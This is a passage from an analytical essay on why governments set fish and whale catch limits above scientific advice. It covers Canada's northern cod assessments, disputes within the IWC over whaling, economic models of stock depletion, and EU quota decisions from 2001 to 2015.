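|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 1,207 | 735 |
| 1981 | 1,368 | 824 |
| 1983 | 1,553 | 1,097 |

Each first estimate was higher than the one before, so the stock seemed to be recovering well. The department later lowered each one by 29% to 40%. The 1986 estimates also rise from year to year, but the department had had less time to lower the later ones. Finlayson, who went through the assessments up to 1990, found no northern cod estimate that the department had later raised.

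CAFSAC agreed with Winters and Keats about the past estimates but not about the current state of the stock. It also asked for research before the next assessment, in June 1987, into questions such as how many fish crews were discarding and whether the catch-rate model's assumptions held. According to Hutchings and colleagues, by 1995 the department had still not properly documented the discards.

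DFO publicly dismissed the Keats report as superficial and biased towards the inshore fishermen who had paid for it. Jean-Jacques Maguire, who later chaired CAFSAC, told Finlayson that the analysis was "somewhat naive" and therefore easy to discount. Bernard Brown, a DFO press officer, recalled the scientists ridiculing its authors for not being fisheries scientists, though he thought the report was "a neat little piece of work". Hutchings and colleagues point out that CAFSAC had reached the same main conclusion from the same data, and that the department never told the public.

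The autumn 1986 survey then found its extraordinary number of cod and seemed to settle the matter. If the survey was right, Winters and Keats were wrong, and the research CAFSAC wanted was not urgent. Hutchings and colleagues suggest this may be why DFO didn't act. That explanation is fairly charitable and probably a good one. The scientists had worried because two indicators disagreed, and now the indicators agreed. But they much more readily accepted one implausible result that suited the department than two careful papers that were unwelcome to it.

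### How the department used an outside review

The inshore fishermen kept complaining, and in August 1987 the fisheries minister appointed a task group of scientists from the United States, Britain and Canada, led by Lee Alverson. The group found that the data were consistent with a 1986 fishing mortality (F) from 0.2 to 0.4. DFO's figure of about 0.2 was at the bottom of that range.

Whether the stock appeared to be growing depended on the value chosen within that range. The group's appendices show that at an F of 0.30, the stock had doubled to about a million tonnes by 1984 and then stopped growing. At a little over 0.40, the group's estimate for most recent years, it had peaked at about 800,000 tonnes in 1984 and was slowly declining. In the summary, which was all a busy minister was likely to read, the group put it more gently, writing that past estimates of growth might have been too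 optimistic but that the stock still appeared to be increasing slowly.

DFO softened the findings further. In *The Science of Cod*, a booklet of February 1988, it told the public that "every calculation" showed a growing stock and that the group had not questioned the credibility of DFO's science. Maguire told Finlayson that the gap between the two assessments had been "quite large", and described the favourable reading as "for publicity, the way we decided to use it". Brown, a public relations man, had wanted the department to admit to the fishermen that its best was not good enough. His employers had rejected his advice, so he had a reason to criticise them, but Maguire had no such reason and gives much the same account.

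It is harder to say why the task group wrote such a mild summary. Finlayson suggests that the group may have shared the official hope that the stock was recovering, or that its members did not want to embarrass DFO's scientists, who were colleagues in the same small profession. He admits his evidence for this is inconclusive.

### Finlayson's interviews

Finlayson was a sociology student at Memorial University, and the thesis became a book in 1994. He interviewed more than a dozen people in and around the department, including scientists, managers and critics. He spoke to many of them in the summer of 1990, when they knew that the estimates had been badly wrong but not that the fishery would close two years later. Their accounts are therefore less affected by hindsight than most.

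Finlayson argues that the data were poor enough to support several readings, and that the most optimistic one prevailed because the department had promised plentiful cod. Nobody had to lie or give an order. "There are no villains in this piece", he writes. Finlayson had set out to find social causes for scientific findings, and researchers who look for such causes usually find some. He also came to like the scientists, which may have made him kinder to them.

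Maguire gave a plainer explanation. When Canada expelled most of the foreign trawlers in 1977, the scientists reasonably assumed that fishing mortality had fallen, and each year they estimated it at about 0.2. A few years later they found that their earlier estimates had been too low, but they still believed the current figure was 0.2. Eventually they saw that mortality in the earlier years had been about 0.4, and that the boats were fishing just as hard as before.

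Both accounts fit the early 1980s equally well. They are harder to tell apart after that, but by 1986 every correction for six years had gone in the same direction, and someone with no attachment to the recovery would probably have started to allow for another.

Another problem was that few people could check the work. Hutchings and colleagues, relying partly on Finlayson, say the department withheld survey data from those of its own scientists who did not normally take part in the cod assessments.

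### The charges of 1997

Hutchings, Walters and Haedrich criticized DFO in a scientific journal in 1997. They complained that the department gave managers one consensus figure with little sign of how uncertain it was, and they quoted internal memoranda, some of them obtained under Canada's access to information law.

In June 1995 the department was drafting a public report on cod in the southern Gulf of St Lawrence. One sentence said that seals and environmental conditions were unlikely to have caused the high death rate among young cod. The assistant deputy minister for science asked whether there was evidence for this and whether it was consistent with the previous year's statement on seals. In response, the regional office removed the sentence, although its scientists had advised that the evidence supported it. The memoranda Hutchings and colleagues cite contain no order from Ottawa to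 remove it.

That August a DFO scientist told the *Globe and Mail* newspaper that the cod had disappeared because of overfishing, and that seals and the environment had nothing to do with it. The department reprimanded the scientist in writing, objecting that the remarks were not balanced and did not match its own report on Newfoundland's stocks, which had hardly mentioned fishing.

The article's best-documented case of softened advice concerns salmon. The aluminium company Alcan had dammed the Nechako River in British Columbia, and in 1986 DFO was preparing to argue in court for a minimum water flow. Several of its scientists thought the salmon needed about 124 cubic metres a second or more, out of a natural flow of about 202. Three of them protested in writing that the report for the minister did not reflect their views. No research scientist attended the briefing, where the minister asked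 for a "more reasonable" demand. DFO went to court asking for 62.8 and later settled for 26.5. One scientist wrote that officials had warned staff to support the minister or "take their game and play elsewhere".

This happened in the same year as the Winters paper, so the department was certainly capable of distorting advice at the time. But Hutchings and colleagues have no similar memoranda in which an official changed a cod estimate before the 1992 closure. Their evidence for those years shows a different fault, in which scientists discounted a colleague's warning.

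### The department's reply

The department's first response was angry. Hutchings (2022), in *Tensions in the communication of science advice on fish and fisheries*, recalls that the department faxed the Canadian media a statement calling the article "science fiction". The deputy minister compared the article to tabloid journalism in a letter to the journal's publisher, according to *Battle over Fisheries Policy*, published by the Canadian Association of University Teachers (CAUT).

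William Doubleday, the department's director general of science, published a more careful reply in the journal. He summarised it for members of Parliament on 6 November 1997, in the Standing Committee on Fisheries and Oceans' *FISH Committee Meeting* (1997). Doubleday said that the critics had quoted selectively, sometimes using only part of a sentence. He said the final Gulf report clearly blamed overfishing and discarding, so no reader could have come away blaming seals. He also said that nobody in the United States or Europe was publishing the missing risk analysis in the 1980s, and compared the complaint to criticising car makers for not building minivans in the 1960s.

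On the reprimand, Doubleday said that the newspaper had asked the scientist about a newly published paper, and that the scientist had attributed to it a conclusion it did not contain. Doubleday also said that 10 of the 14 papers the critics cited to support the scientist's remark had appeared a year or more after the reprimand. The dates in the critics' list match this, though four of the papers are dated 1994 or 1995. The stated reason for the reprimand was that the scientist had contradicted the department's report, which fits the critics' account better than Doubleday's.

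Doubleday, who had chaired CAFSAC for part of the 1980s, told the members that nobody had ever asked him to change data or advice. He conceded that the department had overestimated northern cod from about 1979 to 1989. He was defending his own record, and CAUT reports that he and another senior official were suing Ransom Myers, a former DFO scientist, over similar accusations in the press. His strongest point is that the department held regional meetings about the article in the summer of 1997, and in the reports he read, no scientist said that anyone had tampered with his or her own work. But the scientists were answering their employer, soon after it had told them not to discuss the dispute with journalists.

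Hutchings made a more serious charge the next month. He told the Standing Committee on Fisheries and Oceans (*FISH Committee Meeting*, 4 December 1997) that senior officials had stopped a CAFSAC scientist from briefing the committee of industry and government representatives that recommended quotas. The briefing was due on 2 July 1992, the day the northern cod fishery closed, and would have shown that fishing mortality was rising and stocks were shrinking in all of Canada's Atlantic cod. Two days earlier, the deputy minister had described the decline of northern cod as exceptional. Fishing continued on the other cod stocks, and the government closed several of those fisheries the following year.

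If this is accurate, it is the clearest case in the cod record of officials keeping scientific advice from the people who needed it. Hutchings was working in Edinburgh at the time and did not witness it. He said the committee's minutes supported his account, but the officials' motive is his inference.

Hutchings joined the department only that November, as a postdoctoral researcher. In his 2022 essay, he acknowledges that most interference left no written record and that when he wrote the 1997 article he had not yet seen a 1993 internal report in which DFO's Newfoundland scientists accused management of fostering "scientific deception, misinformation and obfuscation". That report supports him well because it came from inside the department and was not written for the public. His own experience is also evidence. He had written a paper on seals with two DFO scientists, and in 1995 a director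 general who disliked it first barred its lead author from presenting it at a conference, then allowed a talk but no printed copies.

The essay also explains how the forecast that cod would recover in two years reached the public. The head of DFO's northern cod research programme told Hutchings that scientists had strongly criticised the forecast at a meeting in Ottawa, and that officials replied that it was too late because the minister already had the graph. Hutchings adds that some might defend the forecast on the grounds that the cabinet would only pay for a short period of income support.

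The critics themselves disagreed about what to change. Hutchings wanted government science to move to an independent body. Walters, who had signed the same article, told the members of Parliament that scientists and managers should stay together, partly because the managers were so bad at interpreting uncertain results. He preferred using independent reviewers and requiring scientists to speak out. Doubleday made a related argument at a public forum that September. He said that someone has to speak for science when managers make decisions, and that an insider is better placed to do it (summarised in Russell 1997, *Canadian Department of Fisheries and Oceans (DFO) Forum on Fishery Science*).

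### Slijper and the uses of doubt

In whaling, governments chose the members of the Scientific Committee, and whaling companies lobbied those governments. Holt gives two examples from shortly before the IWC was founded. In 1942 the chairman of Salvesen, the largest British whaling company, urged his government to leave the pre-war whaling agreements. In 1945 Unilever, which both caught whales and traded in their oil, asked for a limit of 20,000 units instead of 16,000. Neither got what it wanted, so the companies did not control policy. But a scientist who recommended a large cut was advising the government that had sent him, which was also listening to the industry.

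The best-known dissenter is E. J. Slijper, a Dutch scientist who kept disagreeing with the majority view that fin whales were declining. There were reasons to take his argument seriously. The committee had plenty of records of what the whalers killed, but UW Press' *Science, Whaling, and International Conservation* (2014) judges that the gaps in its knowledge mattered more, including when fin whales began to breed. It could not count the living animals. Its members could also be badly wrong about where whales were. The IWC had closed a large sector of the Antarctic south of the Pacific, where people thought there were few whales. When it opened the sector from 1955/56, the few expeditions that went there had high catch rates, and in one season 40% of the whole Antarctic catch came from there. A lower limit would certainly cost the Dutch company money, and nobody could say with confidence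 how many whales it would save.

The argument is weak because not knowing how many fin whales there are is no reason to keep the existing catch. A limit of 15,000 units may be far too high just as easily as it may be safe. Slijper in effect asked the majority to prove that whaling was doing harm, without asking for any proof from those who wanted it to continue. His government went further in 1958, when the Dutch delegation asked for a higher limit, even though evidence too thin to justify a cut could hardly justify an increase.

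Holt found little evidence that Slijper was dishonest, but Schweder's *Protecting whales by distorting uncertainty* (2000) charges that "one quarter", evidently the Dutch, consistently distorted the uncertainty about fin whales in the 1950s and so prolonged heavy whaling. Schweder says the other side did the same in the 1990s, when a minority of the committee blocked consensus on a new procedure for setting catch limits. Heazle's *Scientific uncertainty and the International Whaling Commission* (2004) observes that governments used many of the same uncertainties to oppose lower quotas before the industry declined and to support a complete halt to whaling in the 1970s, when their interests had changed.

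Slijper's dissent made delay easier to defend, but it probably didn't cause most of the delay. The majority could have named a lower limit without him in the late 1950s but did not. All five Antarctic whaling countries objected to the 1958 limit, and the commissioners overrode even the firm numbers they received in 1963.

### Whether consensus protected the advice

When a committee's scientists agree on one number, governments have less room to pick the advice they like. The IWC's experience from 1969 to 1971 is good evidence for this. After the Japanese members published their own higher estimates, the commissioners set limits above what the majority advised.

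For northern cod, agreement did more harm than good. The agreed number was too high, and managers could not tell from the documents they received that a senior colleague thought so. At the 1997 forum, the fisheries scientist Tony Pitcher said the last thing to do is lock people in a room together to make a decision, because their wish to get along undermines their independence.

Hutchings and colleagues proposed that scientists give managers a table of what each quota would do under each plausible view of the stock. The task group's range for fishing mortality (F) in 1986 is enough to make a rough one. The fleets caught 251,000 tonnes that year. If F was 0.2, the stock was about 1,380,000 tonnes, and if F was 0.4, it was about 760,000. If we leave out natural deaths and growth, two possible quotas would have had these effects.

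| Quota (tonnes) | If the stock is 1,380,000 tonnes | If the stock is 760,000 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | F of 0.20, on target | F of 0.40, twice the target |
| 138,000 | F of about 0.10, half the target | F of 0.20, on target |

A minister could have seen from this that setting the quota too high was a worse mistake than setting it too low. The fleets would take a third of the stock if the quota was too high, whereas most of the cod left uncaught under a low quota would still be in the sea the next year. But the minister received only a single figure, without this warning.

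A table would have made it harder to say afterwards that the science had given no cause for concern, but it would not have forced anyone to be careful. In 1987 DFO had the task group's whole range and publicised the favourable end, and in 1991 the minister set the catch above every option on the scientists' list.

Members of the whaling committee in the 1950s needed to agree on their advice. They could mostly agree that the catch was too high, which committed nobody to anything, and they trimmed their one real proposal to suit the commissioners. The IWC got a firm estimate of the fin whale yield only when it hired three outsiders who did not have to bargain over wording with national delegates.

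## Economic and political explanations of why harvesters prevailed

In 1963 the IWC had a firm estimate that the fleets could take 2,500 units of fin whales a year, but it set a limit of 10,000 units for all species together. Economists and political scientists have four main explanations for decisions like this one. Depleting the stock may have been the most profitable course. Governments may have refused to lower the total before they knew their shares of it. The right to object may have let the government least willing to reduce catches determine the limit. And doubts about the science may have given governments an excuse to wait.

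### Why an owner might use up a stock

Economists used to blame depletion mainly on open access, under which a crew that spares a whale may lose it to another crew. Many concluded that a single owner would look after the stock. In 1973 the mathematician Colin Clark showed that if a stock grows more slowly than money invested elsewhere, even a single owner can earn more by killing all the animals and investing the proceeds.

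The reasoning is easiest to follow with logistic growth, a standard model in which a stock of x animals grows by rx(1 − x/K) a year. K is the size of the unfished stock, and r is its growth rate when there are very few animals. Suppose that the price is constant and catching costs almost nothing. One more animal left in the sea then adds r(1 − 2x/K) animals to the stock's yearly growth. One more animal caught and sold earns the owner d a year, where d is the discount rate, the return on other investments. The owner gains by reducing the stock as long as d is the larger of the two, and should stop when they are equal:

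r(1 − 2x/K) = d, so x = (K/2)(1 − d/r)

If the discount rate d is zero, the owner keeps the stock at half of K, which gives the maximum sustainable yield. As d rises, the owner does best to keep a smaller stock, and once d reaches r, to take everything.

Whale populations grow slowly. Suppose one can grow by at most 5% a year, and its owner can earn 10% a year on other investments. If 100,000 whales remain of an original 200,000, they can supply 2,500 a year forever. An owner who killed them all and invested the money would earn the value of 10,000 whales a year. For a fish population that can grow by up to 15% a year, with a 7% return on other investments, the model's most profitable stock is 27% of the unfished level. That owner overfishes by a biologist's standard, but the fishery lasts, and its yearly catch is 78% of the maximum sustainable catch.

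Holt notes that one of Clark's first analyses was of the southern blue whale, and accepts the conclusion that commercial whaling was "mining", not "harvesting". Clark also found that it pays an owner better to run the stock down gradually than to kill the animals as fast as possible, because fast killing would take a large fleet of ships, each with a working life of twenty years or more, that would soon have nothing to hunt. Salvesen, the British whaling company, behaved much like Clark's owner. It decided that Antarctic whaling was finished, wound down its operations over about seven years and put the profits into road haulage.

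The scientists' 1963 forecasts allow a rough test of whether stopping would have been profitable. They expected that after about 11 years without whaling, the fin whale stock could supply 20,000 animals a year. Suppose 70,000 were left, the number Gulland and Boerema use for 1965 in their example. At a discount rate of 10%, the future catches would have been worth about as much as killing all 70,000 whales immediately. At 5%, they would have been worth more than three times as much. Killing 70,000 whales would have taken several seasons, which makes stopping look slightly better.

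But the scientists probably thought that fin whales reproduced about twice as fast as they really did. At half the growth rate, the wait would have been 22 years and the yearly catch 10,000. To an owner who wanted a 10% annual return, those catches were worth only about 12,000 whales killed immediately, so he would have gone on whaling until none were left. The commissioners can't have reasoned this way in 1963, however, because nobody had yet discovered the error.

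### When scarcity protects a stock

The simple formula leaves out the cost of finding whales. Scarcer whales take longer to find, so leaving one in the sea also makes later hunting cheaper. Suppose the cost of catching a whale doubles whenever the stock halves, with r still at 0.05 and d at 0.10. If whaling stops paying when the stock falls to 10% of K, the owner does best to keep the stock at 16% of K. If it stops paying at 40% of K, the owner does best to keep the stock at half of K, which also gives the largest sustainable catch.

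Clark took rising costs into account and found that extinction brings the owner the most money whenever d is more than twice r, as long as even the last whale would sell for more than it cost to catch. Economists have argued ever since about how often this happens. Sinn (1982) found that under an assumption the economist H. Scott Gordon made about harvesting, even a very slow-growing species should not become extinct. Grafton, Kompas and Hilborn (2007), in *Economics of overexploitation revisited*, estimated the most profitable stock size for four real fisheries, including one for orange roughy, a long-lived and slow-growing fish. In all four, it was larger than the stock size that gives the maximum sustainable yield.

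Clark, Munro and Sumaila (2010) replied in *Limits to the Privatization of Fishery Resources* that the fear that a private owner would cause extinction was "regrettably, not baseless". In a comment on the paper, Grafton and colleagues answered that nobody should presume such an outcome. They wrote that even with very low growth and a much higher discount rate, the most profitable stock may be larger than the stock that gives the largest yield. Clark then pointed out that Grafton and colleagues' own estimates for one of the fisheries did not rule out extinction at every combination of prices, costs and discount rates.

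The history of the stock also matters. Cropper (1988), in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, considers a species that needs a minimum population to survive. If few enough animals are left, killing the rest is most profitable at any discount rate. An owner who would have preserved a healthy stock may therefore wipe out a depleted one.

Blue whales come closest to fitting the simple formula, because the fin whale catch already covered the cost of the voyage and a blue whale cost little extra to catch. Fin whaling had no other catch to cover that cost until the fleets turned to sei whales, and the extra boat-days needed to find fin whales should have made owners more cautious. Scarcity may have protected cod less than it usually protects a stock, because trawlers could still fill their nets from the dense groups that remained.

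Clark's explanation fits northern cod poorly in other ways. Canada planned to rebuild the stock and expected larger catches from it, not to run it down. By 1992 the spawning stock was less than 7% of its size thirty years earlier. In the simple formula, an owner would reduce a stock with an intrinsic growth rate of 0.15 to 5% of carrying capacity only at a discount rate of 13.5%, although about 8% would be enough at the slowest growth rate published for northern cod. More importantly, the ministers were worried about jobs and were not trying to maximise profit.

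Quaas and Stoeven (2013) suggest that public authorities may allow excessive catches because processors, workers and the owners of capital have enough political influence to get the catches they prefer. In their model, privatisation would lower catches at first, so these groups lose from it unless the stock is severely depleted and the discount rate is low. In a case study of Northeast Arctic cod, they find that the losses may be substantial. A plant worker in Newfoundland in 1989 was in much the same position, since a lower quota could end the job that year, while the larger catches it allowed would come later, perhaps to somebody else.

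The Soviet fleet is a problem for Clark's account of whaling. Its managers answered to production targets rather than shareholders, and between 1959 and 1961 the Soviet Union added three large factory ships to the one it had. An owner winding down the business would not have added those ships, though a country competing for a share of the catch might have.

### Agreeing on shares before the total

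When several fleets share a stock, one that limits its catch bears the whole loss but gets only part of the benefit. A fleet that takes 6% of the catch and spares 100 whales can expect to catch about six of them later. A common limit is supposed to solve this by making every fleet hold back together. But a government can't tell how much its own fleet will lose under a lower limit until it knows how the catch will be divided.

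Whaling companies had managed such a division before the war. In 1932 the Norwegian and British companies agreed on a total catch and a quota for each expedition, and they could sell quotas to one another. Holt says that this and a second agreement cut catches by a third from their peak, as intended. The agreements were meant to support the price of whale oil. They broke down when Unilever, which both produced whale oil and dominated the market for it, stopped cooperating. By 1937 Germany and Japan were whaling on a large scale.

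The postwar treaty forbade the IWC to divide the catch, so governments had to do it outside the commission. In June 1958 the British commissioner pointed out that fin whales were declining while factory ships were increasing, and suggested that the five Antarctic whaling countries agree on shares. At a conference in London that November, they provisionally gave the Soviet Union 20% of the catch for seven years and limited it to three new expeditions. The other four could add ships only by buying them from one another, and had until June 1959 to divide the remaining 80%.

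The countries failed to agree on their shares at meetings in Tokyo and London. Norway had already given notice that it would leave the IWC, but promised to stay if the countries settled their shares in time. The Netherlands gave notice two days later and Japan in February. Japan then decided to stay, but Norway and the Netherlands left.

The Dutch position was the hardest to accommodate because the Netherlands had only one factory ship. A country with several, such as Japan, which sent seven to the Antarctic in 1962/63, could respond to a lower limit by keeping some at home and sending the rest with nearly full quotas. The shares that the five governments eventually agreed to reflected this difference.

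| Total limit (BWU) | Dutch quota, 6% | Japanese quota, 41% |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 900 for one ship | 6,150, or about 880 for each of seven ships |
| 10,000 | 600 for one ship | 4,100, or 820 for each of five ships |
| 4,000 | 240 for one ship | 1,640, or 820 for each of two ships |

In 1957/58, catches per expedition ranged from about 500 to 1,600 units. If the Dutch ship needed 500 units to cover its costs, a 6% share was enough only if the total was at least 8,300. Even a Dutch delegate who fully accepted the scientists' advice therefore could not have voted for the limit it implied without ending Dutch whaling. Holt says governments sometimes decided what quota they wanted and then sought a total that would produce it, though the talks were secret and outsiders had to infer much of what happened.

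In 1960 Britain proposed suspending the Antarctic limit so that the countries could settle their shares first. By June 1961 the four countries were close to agreeing on shares of 33% for Japan, 32% for Norway, 9% for Britain and 6% for the Netherlands, with a bonus for the Dutch that depended on how much they had caught by a certain date. The Dutch also wanted a longer season and the right to carry an unfilled quota over to the next one. The IWC rejected the carry-over but, in an effort to bring the Netherlands back, opened the season 16 days earlier, which gave every fleet more time to hunt.

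The five governments signed the agreement in June 1962. By then, Norway and Britain had each sold another factory ship to Japan, so the final shares were 41% for Japan, 28% for Norway, 20% for the Soviet Union, 6% for the Netherlands and 5% for Britain. The last government ratified it in April 1963.

Fixed shares let companies leave the industry with some money. A factory ship was sold with its quota, so a company could get a good price for a ship that was otherwise close to scrap. Britain sold its last expedition to Japan in 1963 and the Netherlands sold its only one in 1964, which raised Japan's share to 52%. Japan wanted the quotas more than the ships, and its government stopped the industry from sending more expeditions. The number of Antarctic expeditions fell from 17 in 1962/63 to ten in 1965/66, while the catch limit fell from 15,000 units to 4,500.

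The timing supports the idea that the dispute over shares had delayed lower limits. But whales were also becoming much harder to find in those years, which alone could have driven companies out. The July 1963 vote is stronger evidence against the idea, because the five governments had ratified their shares three months earlier and still would not accept a limit near the scientific advice. Settling the shares was clearly not enough to produce a low limit, though it may have been necessary.

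Canada did not have to bargain with other governments over most of its cod, although European trawlers caught some of the fish it left. Its own inshore and offshore fleets also competed for the same fish. *Three Pillars of Fisheries* (2014) attributes the collapse to overharvesting and "too many vessels, chasing too few fish". How the catch is shared also matters to the argument over Clark's model. According to the University of Washington's *Contrarian approach could mean more fish* (2007), Ray Hilborn, one of the economists' co-authors on the four-fishery study, thinks that maximising profit will protect fish only where individuals or groups have their own share of the catch.

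### How the right to object raises the limit

A small model shows why a large majority that wants a low limit might not get it. Suppose the existing limit is 15,000 units and 12 of 16 governments must agree to change it. Eleven have no Antarctic fleet and want a limit of 2,500. The other five are whaling countries, which would accept limits no lower than 4,000, 5,000, 6,000, 8,000 and 10,000 respectively.

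If votes were final, a limit of 4,000 would pass with the support of the eleven and the most willing whaling country. With the right to object, the other four whaling countries exempt themselves. The fifth accepted 4,000 only if its competitors did too, so it also objects, and all five return to 15,000. At 8,000, one country still objects and the others follow it. The lowest limit that survives is 10,000, the figure acceptable to the least willing country, no matter how many non-whaling governments favour 2,500.

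In this model, a commissioner who wants a catch limit of 2,500 gets the best result by voting for 10,000, as Holt says many did in 1963. The numbers are invented to show the mechanism, so their match with the real limit is not evidence for the model.

The result depends on whether other countries follow the first objector. Under the 1962 shares, if the IWC set a limit of 4,000 and only the Netherlands objected and went on taking 6% of 15,000, it would catch 900 units and the other four would catch 3,760. The total would be 4,660, so the limit would still achieve most of the intended reduction. If Japan alone objected, the total would be about 8,500. A country with one ship can make the limit fail only if larger ones use its objection as a reason to object too.

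Governments objected to IWC decisions more than once. After the IWC voted in 1955 to lower the limit to 14,500 units from the following year, the Netherlands objected and seven other governments followed, including the United States and Canada, which had no fleets in the Antarctic. The Soviet Union refused to join them and called the reduction "a correct and progressive step", while it was submitting false catch reports. All five Antarctic whaling countries objected to the 1958 limit. In 1965 New Zealand won the three-fourths majority it needed to ban factory ships from hunting sperm whales in warmer waters, but Japan, Norway and the Soviet Union objected.

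The IWC probably would not have done better without the objection procedure. A government that could not object to a limit could still leave, as Norway and the Netherlands did in 1959, and would then be free of all the IWC's other rules too. Removing the right to object would have helped only if governments had more to lose by leaving than by obeying.

The procedure also can't explain why limits eventually fell, because it stayed the same throughout. The whaling countries became willing to accept lower limits. In 1964 Japan and the Soviet Union proposed 8,500 units, and a year later Japan settled for 4,500. The shortage of whales probably accounts for much of that change. Political pressure mattered more later. Peterson (1992), in *Whalers, cetologists, environmentalists, and the international management of whaling*, finds that American efforts to make countries comply were central to the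 stricter rules of 1974 and to the halt to commercial whaling that the IWC adopted in 1982. In the model, such pressure makes objecting less attractive and so lowers the limit that a reluctant government will accept.

For northern cod, opting out was a problem only at the edge of the stock, where the European Community did not accept the ban on fishing outside the 200-mile line. Inside the line, the minister needed nobody's agreement but still set the catch limit above the scientific advice in 1989.

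### Doubt as an excuse, and scientists without influence

Michael Heazle, an Australian researcher, argues in *Scientific uncertainty and the International Whaling Commission* that governments used scientific doubt when it suited them, an argument he developed in a 2006 book. As the bookseller Woodslane summarises it, science does not produce facts so certain that everyone must agree on a decision. Data can support several readings, and decision-makers choose among them according to their interests. Scientists could never say with absolute certainty that whaling threatened the stocks, so governments that had invested a lot of money and prestige in whaling had grounds to refuse each cut in catches.

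If the doubts had been sincere, governments should have been eager to resolve them, but Holt's history describes several occasions when they were not. In 1954 the Norwegian scientist Johan Ruud suggested a meeting with whale researchers from outside the IWC. A year later the commissioners took no action because the meeting would cost money. In 1958 the scientists asked for the catches of each factory ship to find out why the catch of sei whales was rising so fast. The statistics bureau in Norway already had the figures, but they were commercially sensitive and the scientists did not get them. In 1965 the scientists recommended a study of the economics of whaling regulation, which the commissioners put off and then dropped in 1969.

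Opponents of a low limit did not always need to appeal to doubt, though. In 1964 they openly cited the needs of their industries. Heazle's view in its broadest form is also hard to test. A government makes a political choice whether it accepts uncertain advice or rejects it, so either decision would seem to confirm the view.

Holdgate (2007) raises a different objection in a review of Heazle's *Scientific Uncertainty and the Politics of Whaling*. Critics may say the book relies too much on official records and gives too little credit to the conservation movement, which put growing pressure on governments in the 1970s. If so, governments changed how they interpreted the uncertainties partly because voters and campaigners had changed what they wanted.

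The northern cod case is almost the reverse of what Heazle describes. DFO gave a single figure that hid the uncertainty, and this false confidence kept quotas high. Ministers who later set quotas above the advice mostly cited jobs rather than gaps in the science.

Peterson focuses on the scientists rather than on how governments used their work. Political scientists call a network of experts with shared knowledge and policy aims an epistemic community. In theory, its members can change what governments do by agreeing on a position and taking it to their own governments. Peterson describes three groups that competed for influence over whaling policy: industry managers, whale scientists and environmentalists. The scientists were the natural epistemic community, but they never became an effective one.

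The record suggests some reasons why harvesters prevailed. Governments chose the scientific committee's members, and diplomats and other political delegates often attended the scientists' meetings until 1955, when the IWC had to specify that a new sub-committee should consist only of scientists. The scientists also disagreed, in the 1950s about whether the evidence justified any cut in catches and from the late 1960s about how large the yield was. By 1972, calculations implied that fin whales should be increasing, but sightings and catch rates indicated that they were still declining.

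Disagreement among the scientists weakened their influence, but not by much. From 1969 to 1971, when the Japanese members dissented, the IWC set limits 9% to 24% above the majority's advice. In 1963, when the outside experts and the IWC's own scientists agreed, it exceeded their advice by far more. Whether the scientists agreed mattered less than how much following their advice would cost the whaling countries.

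Scientists still mattered. *Science and policy in the International Whaling Commission* (2019) calls the early IWC a "whaling club" and lists better scientific advice as one important reason it gradually turned to conservation. The improved estimates of the 1960s allowed the American delegation to make a specific demand. Governments rejected it at first, but by 1967 they were arguing over a difference of 200 units.

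### Evidence that could tell the explanations apart

Several of these causes can operate at once, so finding one in a case does not rule out the others. *Trade, Tragedy, and the Commons* (Copeland and Taylor, 2009) distinguishes three things that determine whether a country can protect a resource: its power to enforce rules, its excess harvesting capacity and its incentive to extinguish the resource. The whaling countries did badly on all three, at least for blue whales. Canada had much more power over its own fleets and little incentive to extinguish the cod, but it too had more boats and fish plants than the stock could support. Excess capacity is therefore more likely to be a cause in both cases than Clark's incentive or the rules of the IWC.

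The Canadian takeover of 1977 is the closest thing to an experiment, because it removed most of the bargaining between governments and most of the opportunities to opt out. If those had been the only obstacles, the minister should have followed the advice even when it was painful. In 1989 he allowed nearly twice the advised catch, a large excess, though smaller than the IWC's in 1963. Two cases can't show how much of the difference was due to the treaty, because the stocks, the industries and the quality of the advice also differed.

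Company archives would support Clark's explanation if they showed that whaling companies had compared the return on sparing whales with the return on other investments, and had planned their exit before the whales ran short. In government archives, the instructions given to delegates in 1963 would show whether the right to object determined the limit. If Japan and the Soviet Union had been prepared to accept 6,000 units, the commissioners who voted for 10,000 set the limit 4,000 units higher than they needed to avoid their objections.

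A historian could test Heazle's argument by looking at what governments did after scientists resolved a particular doubt. The correction of the ear-plug error in the mid-1960s is a good test case because it showed that fin whales reproduced more slowly than anyone had thought. A government that had opposed cuts only because the evidence was weak should then have supported them. The whaling countries did accept much lower limits in those years, but by then their fleets could no longer find enough whales to reach the old limits.

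## How often quotas exceed advice in fisheries since 2000

Governments around the Northeast Atlantic often set quotas above scientific advice, but rarely by as much as in the whaling and cod cases. The IWC's 1963 limit was about three times the advice, and Canada's 1989 cod quota was nearly twice the advised catch. European Union ministers exceeded the advice in about seven out of ten decisions between 2001 and 2015, but by 2015 their total excess had fallen to 7%. The circumstances of the whaling and cod decisions are more typical, because governments still exceed the advice most persistently when many of them share a stock or when a stock is badly depleted.

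### European Union quotas, 2001 to 2015

The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES) advises governments each year on how much their fleets can take from each stock in the Northeast Atlantic. EU fisheries ministers then set the total allowable catches (TACs) in three days of closed talks. Carpenter, Kleinjans and colleagues (2016), in *Landing the blame*, collected about 3,000 of these decisions and could compare about half of them with ICES advice. Ministers had set 69% of the TACs in that half above the advised level. The excess averaged 471,490 tonnes a year, or 20% of the advised catch.

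The share of TACs above the advice hardly changed over the 15 years, but the overruns shrank. The total excess fell from 33% in 2001 to 7% in 2015. Among the TACs that exceeded the advice, the excess fell from 42% to 18%.

Six species made up more than 80% of the excess tonnage. Ministers set catch limits for blue whiting 52% above the advice on average, horse mackerel and cod 45%, mackerel 22%, sprat 16% and herring 12%. Most of these are shoaling fish that fleets catch in large volumes, so the 20% average is a poor guide to a typical stock. For example, the excess was 9% for haddock and 194% for pollack.

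Countries facing larger advised cuts tended to get quotas further above the advice. The advice would have cut Spain's quotas by 23% from the previous year's level and Portugal's by 24%, but both countries ended up with quotas 37% above the advised level, the largest excess in the EU. Finland had the smallest excess, at 10%, and the advice would have allowed its quotas to rise by 2%. Across the 15 countries, the advised change accounts for 56% of the variation in excess.

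Much of this link may be arithmetic. If the advice stays at 100 tonnes and ministers set a quota of 137, the next year's advice will be a 27% cut from that quota even if the fish stock hasn't changed. An older study by Biais, which Carpenter and colleagues cite, is better evidence. Biais found that from 1984 to 1992 ministers followed the advice closely only when it called for small changes.

Sharing a stock with non-EU countries made less difference than the history of whaling would suggest. Quotas exceeded scientific advice by 24% where those countries held more than a third of the catch and by 19% elsewhere, though the data on these agreements are patchy.

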